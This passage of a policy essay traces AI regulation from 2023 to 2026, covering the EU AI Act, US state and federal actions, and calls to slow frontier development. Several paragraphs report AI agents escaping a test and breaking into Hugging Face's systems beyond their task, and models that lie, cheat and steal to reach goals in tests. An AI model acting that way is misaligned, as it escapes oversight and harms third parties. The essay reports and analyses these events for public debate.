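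The EU model that The Economist endorsed was a mild form of approval before sale, so the choice was also less stark than the leader implied. The EU's draft already required makers of high-risk systems to complete an assessment before selling them, though most could carry it out themselves.

### The research body, the treaties and the missing trigger

The Economist proposed a research body, modelled on CERN, that would study safety and ethics and monitor existential risk. Member states fund CERN jointly because no single country wanted to pay for its particle accelerators alone. The comparison works well for safety research, which is also expensive, but less well for monitoring. CERN's physicists own the machines they use, while the most capable AI models belong to companies that guard them closely. A monitoring body would need a legal right to examine those models, for which CERN offers no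 precedent.

The leader did not define the "plausible evidence" of existential risk that would justify treaties, or say who would judge it. The Economist had just cited the survey of AI researchers, but evidently did not consider it sufficient. A worrying laboratory test, an accident or agreement among experts might count. Without a definition, anyone who opposes tighter rules can always call the latest evidence inadequate. The trigger could be more specific. According to Just Security, California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1bn in damage. Such figures are somewhat arbitrary, but people can tell when a forecast or an event has crossed them.

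OpenAI faces a class action over a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs contend that the autonomous nature of the breach is no defence, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A system that breaks into a company without instructions has done something researchers feared, but it has not threatened humanity. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether this was the evidence The Economist had in mind.

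Marcus and Reuel did not want to wait for such evidence. They called for an International Agency for AI, a neutral non-profit backed by governments, companies, academics and the public. It would develop policies and technical tools together, for example to audit chatbots or estimate the volume of misinformation, and would have experts on call for new kinds of system. Their two models were the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspection rights and whose statute 81 countries approved unanimously, and the International Civil Aviation Organisation, which only advises its members, which make their own laws. The nuclear agency began work only in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bombs, so it is a less encouraging example of speed than they suggest.

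The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* attacked the proposal on libertarian grounds. Marcus and Reuel had said that the agency could ask how governments might penalise the large-scale spread of misinformation. The Reason Foundation replied that experts would then decide what was true, and that rulers who wanted to silence critics could cite the agency as an independent authority. It also rejected nuclear and aviation bodies as precedents because their goals are limited and measurable. It argued that countless people use generative AI for purposes nobody can specify in advance, so it is unclear who would sign an agreement or what inspectors would examine.

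The objection about speech is good, and dropping misinformation from the agency's remit would largely answer it. The objection about inspection is weaker because it assumes inspectors would have to watch the users. They could examine the developers instead, and only a few companies make the most capable models. Just Security points out that these companies depend on specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, which gives governments something physical to control, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Controlling chips would not work for small models, which people can run on ordinary computers.

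Support for the general idea grew quickly. Later in 2023, Marcus welcomed a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers for licensing, auditing, safety reviews before release and international governance.

### What governments have done since

The EU has done most of what the leader asked for, but slowly. The AI Act became law in 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and general enforcement began in August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the core of the scheme, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to the European Parliament, one reason was that technical standards were missing. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines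 in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026.

This delay supports The Economist's complaint that the classification was too elaborate, since the most detailed part of the law has proved the hardest to put into practice. Raposo (2026) is more critical, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments delayed the rules without fixing overregulation. The amendments also added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images, which took effect in December 2026. The ban addresses a present harm of the kind that concerned The Economist, though the leader did not name this one.

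California and New York have adopted disclosure laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Neither lets regulators stop a release, according to Just Security. Illinois has come closest to the inspections the leader proposed. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first by a state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

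The federal government moved from a hands-off policy to something like the medicines model within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

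Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on the same day the government let some American companies use Mythos. By 1 July the government had given permission to reactivate Anthropic's models, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). A week later it cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

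The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as "voluntary" in name only. The think-tank is a critic of the administration, but its description fits the events of June and July, when two leading companies needed official consent to offer their models widely. The legal basis is doubtful. Just Security argued that compulsory licensing would need authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

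The arrangement also lacks a published standard, which in medicines regulation protects both companies and the public. A drugmaker knows what its trials must show. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June that governments should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism. The legal scholar Rozenshtein observed that a "standardless export letter" was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. Others objected to the control itself. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that it could slow American companies and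 help their Chinese rivals.

The federal government thus took the leader's steps in reverse order, controlling releases before it required any disclosure. It did so because of hacking, which fits neither of the leader's categories of danger. Hacking was far more serious than the "mundane" concerns about bias and copyright, and the danger did not depend on any evidence of existential risk.

A weak form of inspection followed. In late September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a pact with the White House promising independent audits and better internal controls. Duball reports that the pact has no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". In December the two sides agreed that the companies should hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

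America still has no dedicated AI regulator. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that the June order divides the work among the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. The paper proposes that a specialist testing centre lead the evaluations instead. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models, is closer to what the leader envisaged.

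Britain kept its existing regulators and, in November 2023, founded a research institute called the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests advanced models and studies their risks, which is much of what The Economist wanted from its CERN-like body, but it belongs to one government and is not a regulator. An international network of such institutes is developing shared methods of measurement, according to *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). The United Nations has also created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026 in Geneva.

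These bodies share evidence and methods, but countries have not agreed on a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, renewed the call for an international agency. Their proposed agency would set common standards for testing and incident reports but would not license every model. They want willing countries to start without waiting for America and China, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis".

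## The leader's place in the debate, from 2023 to 2026

The leader appeared while public debate about AI was changing quickly. When Asterisk's editors began commissioning articles on AI risk in January 2023, they expected to spend most of their effort persuading people outside "a small community of professional worriers" to take it seriously. By June they were describing a "vibe shift". The New Yorker and the Financial Times had published essays that treated AI as a catastrophic threat, Time had run a cover story, and AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had publicly expressed concern. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, had called AI an existential risk. Some people pushed back, dismissing these fears as hysteria or science fiction.

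### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The pause letter of March 2023 asked laboratories for a six-month halt and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 experts had signed by early April. Later that spring, Zoe Strimpel counted 27,565 signatures in The Spectator. She found the number "fairly measly" but thought the publicity had certainly added to the panic.

In an editorial on 7 April, the Guardian (2023) agreed with the letter that the speed of development was alarming, but argued that apocalyptic scenarios drew attention away from already visible problems such as misinformation, discriminatory decisions and the unpaid use of artists' work. It wanted governments to act because it thought OpenAI was unlikely to accept voluntary limits that competitors rejected. It was scathing about Britain's plan, which gave regulators no new powers or money and allowed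 them 12 months to write guidance.

Two weeks later The Economist reached similar conclusions in a calmer tone. Both publications based their case for regulation on present harms, both preferred the EU's approach to Britain's, and neither backed a pause. The Guardian's remark about OpenAI, which The Economist could have used, is a good reason to expect a voluntary pause to fail, but it doesn't apply to the compulsory pause that the letter proposed as a fallback. The two disagreed mainly about extinction, which the Guardian treated as a distraction. The Economist thought it serious enough to plan for, with a research body to watch for evidence, and treaties if they proved necessary.

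At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no specific policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. The New York Times reported it on the front page and then printed readers' letters under the heading *Are the Warnings About A.I. Overblown?* (2023). One reader believed AI was fast approaching a limit in higher abilities such as creativity, a prediction that now looks wrong.

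Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), he resolved to stop signing group statements and predicted that people would see new security risks "coming long before they get here", because merely annoying machines would arrive before dangerous ones. The leader's plan to tighten rules as evidence appears also depends on early warning. Waiting is reasonable if Schneier is right, but the warning may be short if dangerous abilities can emerge suddenly as models grow, as The Economist's science section suggested.

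The Spectator, a conservative British weekly, was the most relaxed of the three publications. In its editorial of 10 June 2023, *Don't stifle AI*, it accepted that AI might pose an existential threat and that some global rules were justified, but it worried more about overregulation. Its main precedent was genetically modified food, a field Britain had led until public anxiety brought in regulation. The industry then grew abroad, and Britons ate its products anyway. The magazine also suspected that AI companies wanted rules in order to hold back smaller rivals, and noted that nuclear inspectors had failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from testing bombs.

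The food precedent shows the harm excessive regulation can do, but not how dangerous AI is. The Spectator was also wrong to say that AI needed no vast capital and that small start-ups dominated the industry. Training GPT-4 had been far too expensive for most start-ups. But its editorial was better than the leader in one respect, because it named hacking, malware and attacks on national-security infrastructure as urgent reasons for protection. The leader's list of existing problems did not include these dangers, which were the ones that led the American government to act in 2026.

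Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, for about 100 political leaders and technology executives. One of the organisers admitted that "we still don't know what the right answer is" in The Economist's *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* (2023), published the week before. The journalist Zoe Kleinman recalls in *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* (2026) that the meeting focused on the gravest threats imaginable from the most powerful systems. The Economist had wanted evidence of existential risk before governments made treaties. The summit produced no treaty, but it made extreme risks a subject for diplomacy much sooner than the leader had proposed.

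The leader was part of this change in opinion, but nothing shows that it caused any of it. The pause letter and The Guardian's editorial came first, and Asterisk's list of landmarks does not include The Economist. By June Sunak was proposing a British research centre and an international body like the nuclear agency, ideas much like those in The Economist's issue. But OpenAI had suggested something similar, and the resemblance alone does not show where Sunak got the idea.

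Direct replies to the leader are also scarce. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) wrote a blog post about the issue in May and quoted the leader on the models' unexpected abilities. Michael Klenk wrote a letter from Delft in reply to the science article on how models could go wrong. The economist Michael Strain argued the same month that governments should try to "maximise the gains and minimise the pain" of disruption, which is close to the leader's position, but he was responding to the pause letter.

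### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The Guardian's complaint about distraction soon became common. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on the debate, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint matters for the leader because it gave far more space to extinction than to present harms. If reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, the leader weakened its own case for regulation.

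Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in America. Participants read five news headlines with their opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

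Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms came in the second experiment, where people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, this drop narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, whose participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even if they had just read about existential threats.

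This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But the experiments measured how a few headlines affected opinions given soon afterwards, and months of alarming coverage might have a different effect. People can also rate every problem highly, while governments and research funders have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented social and environmental harms. It concludes that the effects on funding and regulatory attention remain unknown. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which was roughly The Economist's position.

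### How The Economist's own view changed

The Economist first used the phrase "worry wisely" in May 2015, when it thought machines with superhuman minds and interests of their own were far away and might never exist. It reassured readers that societies already controlled armies, markets and bureaucracies, which are also powerful and can do great harm. It wanted AI systems to be open to scrutiny and to have an off-switch.

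In June 2022 The Economist was more dismissive. It wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include LLMs, were "light-years" from Hollywood's killer robots, because a Terminator is obsessive and these models are "fuzzy". Ten months later, the leader would not dismiss the possibility of extinction. That change was larger than any difference between the leader and the other articles in its issue.

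By July 2025 The Economist's reporting was darker. *Artificially incautious*, a long article on the leading laboratories, explained that companies that feared the technology were speeding up anyway because each believed others would press on if it paused. In carefully designed tests, the strongest models would "lie, cheat and steal" to achieve their goals. The article also undercut the leader's claim that experts overstate risks. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked biologists and professional forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster 2034, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. Both groups predicted too late a date, and the forecasters, whose caution The Economist had cited in 2023, were further off than the experts.

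Anthropic's Mythos model, which was good at finding security flaws, prompted another leader from The Economist in April 2026. *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026) said that a hands-off policy was no longer "politically tenable or strategically wise", and praised Anthropic for withholding the model from general release. The Economist saw the beginnings of a workable system in which trusted users would receive new models first and industry-led bodies would certify them before wider sale. In 2023 it had regarded approval before release as the strictest option and preferred something milder.

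The Economist also saw serious faults in this system. Insiders could protect themselves while everyone else waited, the largest companies would gain power, and an administration it called openly corrupt would have many favours to hand out. It also wrote that AI safety would "eventually" require international co-operation, starting with China. Its 2023 plan had made treaties depend on evidence of existential risk, but this time it attached no such condition.

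In a letter printed under the heading *AI and the associated risks are challenging policymakers to develop regulations quickly* (2026), David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, noted that The Economist had acknowledged the risk of extinction before and asked why the April leader left it out. The question was fair, because the leader referred only to "malevolent AI-induced chaos", although the models had become far more capable since 2023. Krueger's claim that most experts put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5-10% was too strong, because a quarter of the researchers in the 2022 survey had answered zero.

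At the start of July, after the government had restricted and then released Anthropic's Fable model, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* criticised officials for making up rules as they went along. It said their wish to regulate before a catastrophe was understandable, and pointed out that America had founded its central bank and its drug regulator after disasters. But it called a permanent block on powerful models "unworkable" and "undesirable", almost the same two objections The Economist had made in 2023 to a pause.

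This time The Economist gave reasons. It argued that Chinese laboratories were only months behind and that most of their models were available for anyone to run or modify. If officials held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and a sudden release would cause chaos. The Economist therefore wanted an evaluation period and a staggered release. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and industry bodies would judge the models under government oversight. Two weeks later its business pages covered a similar plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body to test frontier models. Other industry leaders endorsed his plan, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026).

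The Economist has therefore opposed blanket stops and demanded outside scrutiny since 2015, but its standard for that scrutiny has become much stricter. The July leader also said that societies adapt best when AI improves "gradually, not in a great lurch". That is a reason not to stockpile finished models, but it is also a reason to develop them more slowly, which the leader did not pursue.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

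In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly with others, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

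On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published the fullest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6-12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is guesswork too, but it extrapolates from something AI agents had actually done.

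Under the plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Companies in democracies would next agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The outside evaluation is a stronger version of the inspections that The Economist proposed in 2023. The plan would give companies time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so, whereas the pause letter called for halting training for a fixed period.

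Amodei nevertheless agreed with The Economist about a pause in 2023, and gave a better reason than the leader had. He argued that it was unclear how researchers would have used the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 have faults that researchers can examine, so he thought a delay of a year or two would be much more useful.

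This argument is strong for laboratory research but weaker for politics, because governments were also short of time. In April 2023 the EU was still drafting its law and Britain had no institute for testing models. If companies had paused for six months and not caught up afterwards, governments would have had six more months to prepare for every later model. It is uncertain whether that would have been worth the delay to AI's benefits, but The Economist did not weigh the two. "Over-reaction" was a defensible judgement in 2023, though the newspaper had not really argued for it.

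Newspaper opinion also shifted. None of the three editorials of 2023 supported a pause, but on 17 September 2026 The Irish Times (2026) said it was time for one and that the industry could not set its own rules. Four days later, its column *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) accepted that slowing down would be hard practically and politically but called it the right decision.

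In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, a hostile account, the veteran AI researcher Goertzel (2026) wrote that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei and that Hassabis did so more cautiously. Critics suspected commercial motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model might not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the calls might be sincere but thought a slower pace would suit the leading laboratories strategically.

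The Economist had made the same kind of objection to Musk in 2023. It suspected him because he was a latecomer who would benefit if rivals stopped. The critics of 2026 instead suspected the leading companies, which might welcome a rest from an expensive race. Opponents of a slowdown have interests as well, and motives cannot settle the argument if nearly everyone in it has one. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, urged developers to "run as fast as you can".

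The claim that nobody could enforce a pause has held up better. The White House resisted Amodei's call. China described it as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Amodei acknowledged that even among American companies, some forms of co-ordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

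But "unenforceable" is too sweeping. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could keep a company's model off the market, although stopping a release is easier than detecting secret training. Avi Parrack, of the research group Forethought, responds to the fear of losing to China in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026). Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, a lead of several years, but leads in research by only a few months. America could therefore limit the computing power that laboratories spend on research and keep deploying the models it has, risking only its smaller lead in research.

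Parrack's argument shows that America might be able to risk a slowdown, but not that China would join one. It also depends on computing power being scarce. In its April leader The Economist called computing power "a commodity" that governments could not easily control, yet in July it gave a chip shortage as one reason Chinese laboratories might take longer to match Mythos. If chips are scarce enough to hold China back, governments can also count and restrict them.

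Companies can also slow down without enforcement. OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face incident was voluntary, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run.

A report summarised by Fudan University, in Shanghai, explains why a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind while its competitors carry on. The report recommends that leading laboratories in several countries suspend work at the same time, provided each can verify what the others are doing. Amodei's resident evaluators could do part of that checking, but only in companies that let them in.
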